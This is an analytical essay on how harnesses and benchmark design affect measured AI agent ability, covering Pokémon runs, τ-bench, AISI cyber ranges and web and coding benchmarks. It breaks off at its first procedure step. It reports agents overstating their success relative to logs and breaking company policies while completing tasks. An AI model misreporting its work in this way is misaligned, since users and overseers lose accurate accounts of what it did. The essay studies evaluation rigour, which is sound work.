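In Pokémon, the harness can do much of the playing. As readers of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* pointed out, a program called PokeBotBad finished *Pokémon Red* in 1 hour 48 minutes in February 2017, a time that no human beat for almost a year. PokeBotBad was a conventional program with no language model. Since software alone can play the whole game, the software around a language model could account for almost any share of the model's success in finishing it.

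### Two harnesses with the same parts

In April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models' harnesses had the same basic parts but differed in the details. Each harness gave its model advice on how to approach the game, a screenshot with extra marks on it, some facts from the game's memory, help finding routes, and a tool that turned the model's text into button presses. Each also used a second copy of the model to review the first one's play.

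| Feature | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the screenshot | A coordinate grid, with colours for squares the character can and can't walk on | A grid with more detailed text labels |
| Data from the game's memory | Key facts about the current situation | The character's position, the team and details of the map |
| Text map | None | A map that filled in as Gemini explored |
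| Pathfinding | A tool that walks to any reachable square on the screen | From 14 April, another copy of Gemini that plans longer routes |
| Advice from a second copy | Occasional criticism when Claude seemed stuck | A review every 25 turns, with suggestions for what to do next |

The text map probably made the biggest difference, because it let Gemini look up where it had been instead of working it out from screenshots. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project page for the stream, Joel Zhang argues that the map isn't cheating, because people build mental maps as they play and language models can't yet do so on their own. That is a fair reason to supply a map if the aim is to see how Gemini reasons once it knows where it is. But the run then provides little evidence of whether Gemini can keep track of a place by itself.

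The pathfinding help is harder to compare. Claude's tool could only reach squares on the screen, so Claude had to choose each intermediate stop and needed to know roughly which way to go. Gemini mostly chose its own steps until Zhang added the pathfinder, a copy of Gemini instructed to find routes. The copy's reasoning imitated breadth-first search, a standard method that finds a shortest route by listing every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target.

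The essay called Claude's tool arguably the better one. A commenter disagreed because Gemini's pathfinder could plan a walk halfway across a map, as long as Gemini had already explored the squares along the way. Planning a long walk one screen at a time also gives a model more chances to forget why it set out.

The pathfinder counts as environmental help. Gemini itself did the searching, but Zhang supplied the method and set up a separate copy of the model solely to find routes. With this setup, Gemini got through a maze in Team Rocket's hideout that it had previously failed to solve.

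The second copy of Gemini is a similar case. Its reviews included a "walkthrough", which came from the model's own training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided it would be unfair. Gemini's harness wasn't better than Claude's in every respect, though. Claude already kept notes, while Zhang's June 2025 list of possible improvements still included letting Gemini write down important things.

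### Why the first finish didn't settle which model was better

Zhang answered the question of which model was better by saying "You can't really make direct comparisons", because the two had different tools and received different information. He also wrote that Claude's framework had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, so the difference between the harnesses was a large part of the point of his project. Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product team for Google's AI Studio, mentioned the different harness when he publicised Gemini's lead.

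One reader objected that the essay was attacking a straw man, since nobody had called the stream a rigorous test. The reader added that getting so far with a fairly light harness was still a win for the model. The second point has some merit. Gemini's finish in May showed that a language model with that much help could complete the game, which none had done before. But it could not show that Claude would have failed with the same help.

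The action counts made Gemini's lead look bigger than it was. The claim that Gemini needed a third of the effort came from comparing its roughly 68,000 actions with Claude's 215,000 or so. But Claude had made its last real progress at about 118,000 actions and had then been stuck for some 500 hours. Each day Claude stayed stuck made Gemini look more efficient, although neither model's ability had changed. The counter on Gemini's stream had also missed roughly the first 48 hours of play.

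### Repairs during the run

Every developer discussed here adjusted the harness. David Hershey told Engadget that he spent an "ungodly number of hours" on an early version before Claude could leave the character's house and find Professor Oak, who gives the player their first Pokémon. Hershey did most of this work before the public stream began, whereas Zhang did much of it while Gemini was playing.

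Some of Zhang's changes were general. When Gemini started hallucinating about how floors connected, he edited the prompt to discourage it from planning routes across several maps. Other changes addressed a particular obstacle. For example, he added a helper for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. According to the project page, Gemini could occasionally solve those puzzles without the helper, but the helper made it more reliable.

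Zhang says the only hint he gave Gemini about a specific challenge was to talk to a member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key. Having to talk to him twice was a bug, which the game's makers fixed in *Pokémon Yellow*. The hint was small, but an agent that had already talked to him once would have had little reason to try again.

There may have been another exception, a direct instruction about a particular place. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that when the maze on floor B3F of the hideout baffled Gemini, Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze. Gemini eventually refused and left the floor, so the instruction apparently didn't help.

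Repairs help more than you would expect from their number because developers make them where the agent is stuck. In the imaginary 20-stage game with one very hard stage, the agent needed about 1,021 attempts, 1,000 of them on the hard stage. If a helper raises the agent's chance of passing that stage from 0.001 to 0.5, the total falls to about 23. Someone who saw only the totals might think the agent had improved more than fortyfold, even though it is no better at the other 19 stages.

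Zhang partly addressed this problem by starting a second run with a finished harness. It began on 17 May 2025, and he restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude model. Gemini had no memory of the first run. Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini hopelessly stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start over.

The first run took 813 hours, and Karten and colleagues report that a later run by Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406. The finished harness probably accounts for some of the reduction, but the later run also used a newer release of the model, and luck varies from run to run.

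The second run is much better evidence than the first because nobody intervened to help Gemini. But the harness still contained what Zhang had learned from watching Gemini fail at the same game, so it included the boulder helper from the start.

### Three models on one harness

An anonymous developer came closer to a fair comparison in April 2025. *Research Notes* describes how the developer extended a basic harness that Hershey had made public, piece by piece, and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on substantially the same version.

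| Part of the harness | What the developer observed |
|---|---|
| Coordinates on the screenshot | Claude could tell which square it was asking to walk to. |
| Colours for walls and open ground | The models tried to walk through fewer obstacles. |
| A label naming the current area | The models invented fewer locations. |
| Labels that the model places on the map | These helped a little, but one wrong label could mislead a model for hundreds of actions. |
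| Marks on squares already visited | These helped slightly, and more after the prompt mentioned a search method that programmers use. |
| Maps that the model draws in text | These probably did more harm than good. |
| Advice from a second copy of the model | This helped on balance, but the second copy sometimes believed the first one's mistakes. |

The coloured overlay put red squares on obstacles, cyan on open ground and maroon on people. Without it, all three models wasted a lot of time trying to walk through walls or along paths that didn't exist. The developer concluded that the models couldn't get around even vaguely competently without it. With the overlay, they still sometimes walked into red squares, or mistook open ground for a building and paced up and down looking for the door.

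The location label was a line of text naming the current town or area, which the software read from the game's memory. Without it, the models readily made up a location and acted on it. The developer had seen one speculate that it must have teleported four cities away. Even with the label, models often argued that it was wrong, until a stern warning was added to the prompt that the label came from the game's memory and they must trust it. Much of the label's benefit therefore depended on this added warning.

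The result for text maps seems at odds with Gemini's stream, where a text map clearly helped. The difference may be that Zhang's software filled in the map as Gemini explored, while the models in *Research Notes* had to draw their own. Their maps had inconsistent coordinates and pointed the wrong way. The models did badly even when the developer replaced the screenshot with accurate data about which squares were blocked. A later version of the harness gave the map as a list of coordinates, which worked better. A checklist that only recorded whether an agent had "a text map" would miss these differences.

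When Claude and Gemini shared a harness, the developer wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better. Gemini saw somewhat more, but Claude was quicker to notice when its assumptions were wrong. The developer suspected that Gemini had got further on its stream only because it could make out one tree that Claude couldn't tell apart from the trees around it. Later observers attributed Gemini's success there to its memory of walkthroughs. Either explanation would be a real but narrow difference between the models.

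The third model, o3, had the best opening. In one run, it went straight to the staircase in the first room, which the other two always missed, and chose its first creature about as quickly as possible. But it persisted in its mistakes, and its better memory for earlier text made this worse. It once spent about 800 actions treating another spot as a Pokémon Center, and in Professor Oak's laboratory it searched the wrong place for hundreds of actions because it had recorded the wrong coordinates.

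Even here, the three harnesses weren't quite identical. Claude received the game's text in about seven pieces, followed by a screenshot. Gemini didn't consistently use the image unless the text came in one long block. o3 tended to ignore information returned by a tool, so the developer moved it to a separate message. An identical format would have made at least two of the models look worse for reasons unrelated to Pokémon.

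The experiment has clear limits as a measurement because the developer added parts one after another and watched what happened, rather than running each model many times with and without each part. Play cost about $30 for 2,000 steps, enough to choose a creature and reach the next town, and the developer didn't want to pay an estimated $1,500 to get a model through Mt. Moon. The observations about the overlay and the label are convincing because the failures without them were so obvious. The ranking of the models is much less reliable, since it is based mostly on the opening hours of the game.

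### Later finishes with less help

Later runs showed that language models can win without the maps and helpers used in the early finishes. In about March 2026, a Gemini model finished *Pokémon Blue* without the text map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the data on which squares were walkable. It still had some help, because it could write and run its own programs to find routes, but it had to do the work that Zhang's harness had done for its predecessor.

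GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had also finished the game from raw screenshots. Such harnesses still have to press the buttons and carry the model's history from one turn to the next. In the same article, OpenAI stresses that harness design choices matter and argues that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded too much of the model's reasoning.

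These finishes show that the newer models no longer needed the maps and helpers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may have needed them in 2025 because it was worse at interpreting the screen and got lost more easily. Its original finish is therefore still weak evidence of what it could do without them.

Claude's harness also changed, despite its reputation for staying simple and steady. By the time Opus 4.5 played, Hershey had removed a number of prompts tailored to the game. He had also labelled as obstacles the floor tiles that send the character spinning through a maze, and made the software wait until the spinning stopped before taking a screenshot. The last two changes made Team Rocket's hideout easier, and Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get through it. The model had clearly improved in other ways, such as recognising doors and using its notes, so these two changes don't fully explain its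 success, but how much they contributed is unknown.

The same problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.6, which never got out of Victory Road, and Opus 4.7, which finished the game. Hershey gave Opus 4.7 a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots to look at later. It could also enter more button presses in one turn. Other changes had made the harness weaker. It no longer included a second copy of Claude to criticise the first one's play, hints about the graphics, much of the general advice, or the limits on notes and button presses that had helped to prevent mistakes.

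Some of these changes probably helped and others probably hurt, so their overall effect could be positive or negative. The observers who followed the project most closely don't know how Opus 4.6 would have done with the newer harness.

The best evidence that the model mattered is that Opus 4.7 recognised the boulder switches without using the zoom tool. The screenshot tool helped in smaller ways. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop, then used a saved picture to correct itself after coming across the real shop. One viewer thought the zoom tool had less effect than a change that let Claude press the A button several times in one step during menus and dialogue. Claude then needed fewer steps to escape from wild creatures, which left more room in its input for the puzzles.

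### Steps and hours that can't be compared

Changes like that also make most speed comparisons unreliable, because how much a model can do in one step depends on how much input the harness allows. Suppose the character has to walk ten squares to a door. A model that can press only one button per step needs ten steps, while a model that can queue button presses needs one. A model with a pathfinder might cross the whole town in one step.

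Opus 4.7 therefore had an advantage over Opus 4.6 in step count simply because it could queue longer sequences of button presses. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. But Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because the newer model could use them well, and an older model might only have made its mistakes faster.

Comparisons between companies' models are even less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first finish of *Pokémon Blue* took 106,505 steps and 813 hours. GPT-5.1 later finished *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer and more complex game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. GPT-5.1 was about 11 times as fast by steps but only 7.5 times as fast by hours, because each step took longer. Neither ratio measures how much better it plays, since the games and harnesses also differed.

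The hours a run takes depend on how quickly a company's servers respond and how much the model writes before it acts. For Gemini's first run, they also include the time it spent stuck before Zhang built the tool that got it out. Developers can also change the pace on purpose. TecnoAndroid reports that in Andrew Boyd's run with the decision model Jev, the rate of decisions was cut from about one a second to one every six seconds to stop Jev repeating itself. That change alone could make a run six times as long, or shorten it if it prevented enough loops.

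Counting button presses or frames of game time on the same game avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't remove the effect of a map or a helper. The obvious solution is to have every model play the whole game through the same harness. This hadn't happened by the end of 2025, partly because of the cost, as the developers of the three main streams each had free access to only one company's models.

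### A player that picks from a list

The clearest case of a harness taking over a player's work is Boyd's run, in which Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week. A harness can take over work by giving the player a list of options. If a character is standing in a bedroom at the start of a game, a player who chooses buttons has to recognise the staircase, work out where it is and press the right directions in order. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 got stuck on this for 50 to 70 actions at a time. A player who chooses from a list might see "go downstairs", "use the computer" and "stay here", with a note that the player hasn't been downstairs yet. When the player picks the first option, the software walks the character there.

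The quality of the list then matters at least as much as the player. Boyd's software needed 474 logged changes to get there, mostly repairs, and some of them were made because the player had failed. Claude Opus 5 also cut the text that Jev received by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words, on advice from the company TypeSafe.

Christian Mathiesen's separate project suggests how Jev plays without a list of legal actions. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and, according to Downing, "never left Pallet Town". In a later version, software reads the game's memory and lists the legal actions, and Jev only has to pick one. In Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Professor Oak explains that Jev only knew where to go because it had a guide. The line leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, which sells guides for software users, but it fits the project's design.

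Boyd's run and Mathiesen's first version both used Jev, but Boyd's finished the game and Mathiesen's never left the first town. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because different people wrote the software and Boyd's run had help from Opus 5 and from viewers that Mathiesen's may not have had. Still, the help around the model seems to be the only plausible explanation for a gap that large.

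Jev's contribution to the finish is less clear. It chose between the options, and bad choices slowed it down. But the game keeps the player's progress after a defeat, so even an agent that chooses poorly may finish if the list of options is good enough. Boyd could test this by having a program pick at random from the same lists. If that program also finished in about a week, Jev's choices would account for very little of the result.

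### PokéAgent's standard conditions

Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge to separate the model from the harness. They argue that the earlier runs used different games, harnesses and rules, so it was impossible to attribute success to any one part. They describe each system along five dimensions:

- state representation, which is how the game's situation reaches the agent
- tools, such as a pathfinder
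- memory
- feedback on the agent's play
- fine-tuning, which is extra training of the model itself

The scheme fits the earlier runs fairly well. The overlays, location labels and text maps count as state representation, and the second copies that criticised Claude and Gemini count as feedback. Boyd's list changed how the situation was presented to Jev, and it was also a tool, because software carried out whatever Jev picked. An evaluator could change one of the five dimensions while holding the other four fixed.

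In their own comparison, all five models played the opening of *Pokémon Emerald* with the same harness. The software gave them the team's species, levels and health but not the state of puzzles, the moving obstacles or the items, so they still had to look at the screen. The harness still helped considerably. A central agent kept a route plan and used specialised helpers to handle battles, solve gym puzzles, review its own play and check whether it had reached a goal. It also had a pathfinder and a tool for looking up knowledge.

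Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, taking about 1.8 times the human average of 1:22:05. It used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro but took less time, because the game kept running while the models thought. GPT-5.2 fell between the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both time and cost, and Sonnet cost three to four times as much to run as the Gemini models.

Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and route. If luck can triple the time for one short stretch, then a single playthrough by each of two models is weak evidence of which is better, even on the same harness. The gap between Sonnet and Flash is too wide for luck to explain, since Sonnet's fastest run took more than twice as long as Flash's average.

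Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what the models can do without it. All five had the same pathfinder, so their times aren't evidence that they can navigate without one. A shared harness may also suit some models better than others, as the three formats in *Research Notes* suggest.

Without any harness, the models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, and got stuck in dialogue loops. Part of this result follows from the setup, because a model can't remember what it has just tried unless software preserves its history. A person without that memory would also make little progress, so the result doesn't prove that the harness was responsible for everything the models achieved with it.

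A more informative comparison used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the harnesses in which these companies' models write software. Although these harnesses keep a history and offer tools, agents that used them lost track of their progress and made false assumptions about what they had already done. The same underlying models succeeded with the Pokémon harness. In late 2025, no model made non-trivial progress without a sophisticated harness, but the vision-only finishes of 2026 suggest that the strongest models no longer need one.

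The public competition on the same route showed how much the rest of the system can matter. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached all 15 milestones. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. Its agent finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds, while the fastest entry that relied on a language model and a harness took 1 hour 29 minutes. The best human speedrunner took 18 minutes.

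Even under shared rules, the ranking depends on what the evaluator measures. A team called Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest steps, 649 compared with Heatz's 1,608. Its agent did more with each step but spent longer reasoning while the game kept running.

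## Do tests of practical work contain the same kinds of help?

Benchmarks of practical work contain most of the kinds of help found in games such as *Pokémon*, though the help is often harder to see. Companies often rely on these benchmarks to judge whether an agent can answer customers, use websites, repair programs or test a network's security.

### Full marks for doing nothing

Some tasks in τ-bench test whether an agent will refuse a request that the rules forbid, such as an airline customer asking to change a non-refundable ticket. A refusal leaves the airline's database unchanged, so the benchmark counts an unchanged database as a success. An agent that returns an empty reply without looking anything up therefore also passes.

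Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It outscored an agent built on GPT-4o on the airline tasks, where the GPT-4o agent passed 35%.

Newer models had the same problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on the 50 airline tasks, all with the same harness, and at least seven scored below 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 at medium reasoning scored 30%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%.

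That doesn't make those models worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. The do-nothing agent passes the 19 tasks that call for no change and fails the 31 that call for one. GPT-5 passed 15 tasks in all, so it must have failed at least four of the 19, probably by making a change it should have refused. Those 19 tasks do catch agents that give in to customers, but passing them isn't evidence that an agent knows the rules.

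The higher scores are hard to interpret too, because the overall score doesn't separate the 19 tasks that call for no change from the 31 that require action. Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. It completed 8 of the 31 that required action (26%) if its passes included all 19 of the others, and 27 of the 31 (87%) if they included none. The actual rate is probably somewhere between.

The benchmark's makers have since revised it, but it isn't clear whether they removed the credit for doing nothing. Yao and colleagues now direct users to a successor, τ²-bench, which includes code fixes. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has also made many corrections to the airline and retail tasks. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues still described the original benchmark as measuring success by the final database, which would mean agents could still get credit for doing nothing.

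An evaluator could close the gap by also checking whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't be changed.

Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to examine ten widely used benchmarks for two kinds of flaw. The first lets an agent complete a task without the ability being tested, and the second lets it pass without completing the task. Seven benchmarks had the first kind and seven had the second. For example, KernelBench evaluates programs written for graphics chips, but its tests varied only the numbers given to each program, not the size or arrangement of the data. Programs that would have failed on other arrangements passed, which raised the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

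### Steps the test has already taken

A work benchmark can do part of the job before the agent starts, just as a game hint may reveal the next move. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, has three levels of difficulty that differ in how much help the agent gets. At the easiest level, the agent gets the output of the original code and only has to find the answers in it. At the middle level, it gets instructions for running the code in a ready-made software environment. At the hardest level, it has to install the required software and work out how to run the code.

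An agent that does well at the easiest level and badly at the hardest can read results but struggles to produce them. Someone who saw only its score at the easiest level might think it can reproduce research. Cybench, a set of security puzzles, allows a similar comparison between a guided mode, which breaks each puzzle into smaller questions, and an unguided mode.

Most benchmarks have only one level of assistance, so readers have to identify the supplied steps themselves. Mind2Web, a test of web agents, uses saved copies of web pages and a recorded route through them. The agent predicts the next action at each step, and the following step starts from the recorded route whatever the agent chose. A wrong click therefore loses the agent one mark but doesn't affect later steps. If an agent got 90% of steps right and its errors were independent, it would complete a ten-step task without an error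 only about 35% of the time.

The recorded route can also make an agent look worse. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can't explore the saved pages and have to follow the reference route. An agent that tries another way to reach the same result gets no credit for it.

A complete set of instructions is also a form of help, because someone has already found out what the customer wanted and written it down. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) leaves that work to the agent. The agent must build a customer service agent for a business, given the company's records, an existing codebase, spending limits and a simulated client who knows the requirements. The benchmark then tests the finished product on simulated customers that the agent didn't see while building it.

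The models communicated almost nothing to the client, searched the records superficially, and tended to deliver the first design that ran. A benchmark that put all the requirements in the prompt wouldn't have revealed how little they communicated.

### Networks where nobody is on guard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models simulated company networks to break into, to test whether they could carry out cyberattacks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

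The networks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Letting a model set off alarms without penalty helps it in much the same way as the rule on lost battles in *Pokémon Red*. One noisy mistake can get an intruder thrown out of a guarded network, but in The Last Ones the model could make the same mistake any number of times and carry on from where it was. AISI already knew about this problem. Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of earlier security tests in a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

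AISI has since built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted way in.

| Simulated network | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defenders or defensive software | Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts in later tests |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | No active defenders or defensive software | Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts in later tests |
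| Zero Energy | Automated protection on individual computers and stronger access controls, but no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end |

The later results for the first two networks come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

The earlier tests left open whether models could succeed where defences were in place. The Zero Energy result shows that they can, but the test still gave them some help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no person or AI system responded to incidents, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also disabled the models'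 own safeguards to measure what they could do without them.

A setup error also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the extra access helps. It wasn't enough by itself, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, presumably with the same error in place.

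Whether leaving out defenders inflates a test result depends on the organisation the result is applied to. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described two exercises in which its own staff played the attackers. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that the first organisation's security team never flagged the testers as they spread through its systems. The second organisation's team caught and isolated the first attempt, so the testers had to continue as if they had already broken in, and the team intercepted part of that as well.

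A simulation without defenders therefore models the first organisation fairly well but the second poorly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view of Zero Energy. Its deputy technical chief, Peter Haigh, said the result didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

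The simulations can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI noted that this failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Results also depend on how long the evaluator lets a model work. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

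### Easy websites, frozen websites and live ones

By early 2025, the developers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, were reporting success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. Xue and colleagues doubted that the agents were that good, so they created Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, and had people judge the results.

| Agent | Tasks completed on Online-Mind2Web |
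|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Operator and Browser Use had looked about equally good on WebVoyager, but Operator completed twice as many of the new tasks. Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Both benchmarks use live websites, so frozen pages can't explain the drop. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and many of its tasks have shortcuts. To measure this, Xue and colleagues built an agent that only typed a query into Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of tasks from the new benchmark. On the hardest third of the new sample, it solved about 3%.

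The comparison has other confounds. Xue and colleagues gave each agent the right website to start from and told it not to use Google, because they wanted to test navigation. This completed one step for the agent but removed a tool that real users would allow. WebVoyager's results also came partly from an automatic judge that tended to accept agents' false reports of success. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human judgments only about 74% of the time.

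On the new benchmark's easy tasks, which took a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. The old scores near 90% were therefore reasonable evidence that an agent could handle short tasks on familiar sites, but not that it could use the web in general.

Agents have improved since then. *BrowserForge* (2026) lists a score of 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web for an agent called Navigator, from the same automatic judge that had given Operator 59.0%. The low scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the best web agents now, but they still show how much an easy benchmark can overstate an agent's ability.

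Frozen and simulated sites don't always inflate agents' scores either. In WebArena, agents work on copies of websites, including a shop and a forum, and GPT-4 completed only 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. WebArena is simpler than the real web mainly because it has less variety. Developers can build full working copies of only a few sites, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can cope with an unfamiliar layout.

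Live websites can also cause competent agents to fail. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, 47% were impossible or had an outdated reference route. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that changing content makes results hard to reproduce, and that tests meant to keep out bots interfere with automated evaluation. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken the grading of 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser in OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop jobs. As a result, one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

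Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend freezing a benchmark's environment on release, whereas Xue and colleagues recommend live sites. A developer comparing a new version of an agent with the old one needs pages that stay the same, but someone choosing an agent to book their travel needs to know how it handles pages that change. Even Online-Mind2Web is easier than the real web, because its designers left out sites with strong bot protection.

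*WebPageBench* (2026) keeps the task fixed and changes one part of the page, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. If an agent can book a room with one and not the other, the evaluator knows that the date control made the difference, which they couldn't learn by comparing two whole websites.

### Coding harnesses that score about the same

In Pokémon, whether a model finished the game or never left the first town could depend on the harness. The evidence from coding suggests a much smaller effect.

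In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the research centre imec ran two models through three popular coding harnesses on the same 64 repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects.

| Model | Solved with Codex | Solved with Claude Code | Solved with Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 (48%) | 33 (52%) | 28 (44%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33 (52%) | 32 (50%) | 32 (50%) |

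The largest gap for either model was five tasks. With only 64 tasks, luck could easily produce a gap that size, though the test was also too small to rule out a real difference of a few points. The harness had a clearer effect on cost. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on a full set of tasks cost about $23 in computing time with Codex and $45 with either of the other harnesses.

When imec used Pi, one or two agents repeatedly got stuck in a loop and ran until the four-hour limit. This happened with both models. imec based Pi's figures on runs without the problem, which made the harnesses look more alike. Excluding the loops is reasonable if a fix is on the way, but a customer who installed Pi that week would have encountered them.

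METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found something similar with a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR normally uses general-purpose harnesses, and critics suspected that models could do more with specialised ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models.

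METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. To check whether the differences in time horizon could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

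The specialised harnesses may have been at a disadvantage. Developers designed them for users who check in on the work, but METR ran them with no user present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more if the user wanted. METR also thought the agents might have done moderately better if told not to give up early.

These findings are good evidence that choosing between established coding harnesses makes little difference to success rates. They don't show that a harness contributes little, because all the harnesses that imec and METR tested let the model run commands, see the results and try again. The comparisons therefore can't measure the effect of that help, which is the most important kind. The large effects in Pokémon came mostly from supplying something a model lacked, such as a map or a record of where it had been. A model that already works well with text and a command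 line has less to gain from extra tools.

### What real work has that the tests leave out

In most of these tests, the evaluator can restore the environment after a mistake, but an employer often can't. Mistakes that change something also affect the outcome most. *SABER* (2025) separated the actions in τ-bench that change a record, such as issuing a refund, from those that only look something up. Each record-changing action above or below the expected number cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time, a 90% cut in the odds means succeeding about one time in 11. Part of this effect comes from the grading, which checks the database, because looking something up doesn't change it.

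Benchmarks also often ignore the rules an agent breaks while reaching a correct result. ST-WebAgentBench added company policies to WebArena's tasks. *WebForge* (2026) reports that the completion rate fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when only completions that followed the policies counted, which means agents had broken a policy in nearly four in ten completions.

Clear goals are common in benchmarks partly because designers remove unclear ones. Xue and colleagues filtered out tasks with vague instructions because the judges couldn't have agreed on what counted as success. This makes the score more reliable, but it also removes cases where an agent should ask a question. The models' failure to ask questions in τ^τ-Bench suggests that this is a weakness, at least in that setting.

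Other people are also missing from these tests or follow a script. τ-bench has a simulated customer, but no colleague who changes the same booking while the agent is working on it. The security simulations had no defenders who could notice an intruder and adapt.

The lack of an automatic check is the hardest feature of practical work to reproduce, because a benchmark needs some way to produce a score. FrontierCyber comes closer than most benchmarks. It tests agents on real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), its designers plant no flaws and give no hints, so they don't know in advance how hard a target is or whether a model can succeed. Software checks the clear successes, and human experts help judge the rest.

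*WebPageBench* recorded what its agents said they had done separately from what the page logged. The agents claimed success far more often than the log confirmed it, and the size of the gap depended on the harness. In ordinary use, someone who asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking may have only the agent's message to go on, and may not learn that the agent failed until the hotel charges them.

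## How can an evaluator measure the environment's share?

A single score can't show how much of an agent's success came from its environment, so an evaluator has to run more tests to measure this. A sensible procedure is to state the claim, list the help the agent gets, run control agents, change one feature at a time, and test in environments that are new to both the agent and the designers of its harness.

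### Step 1: State the claim

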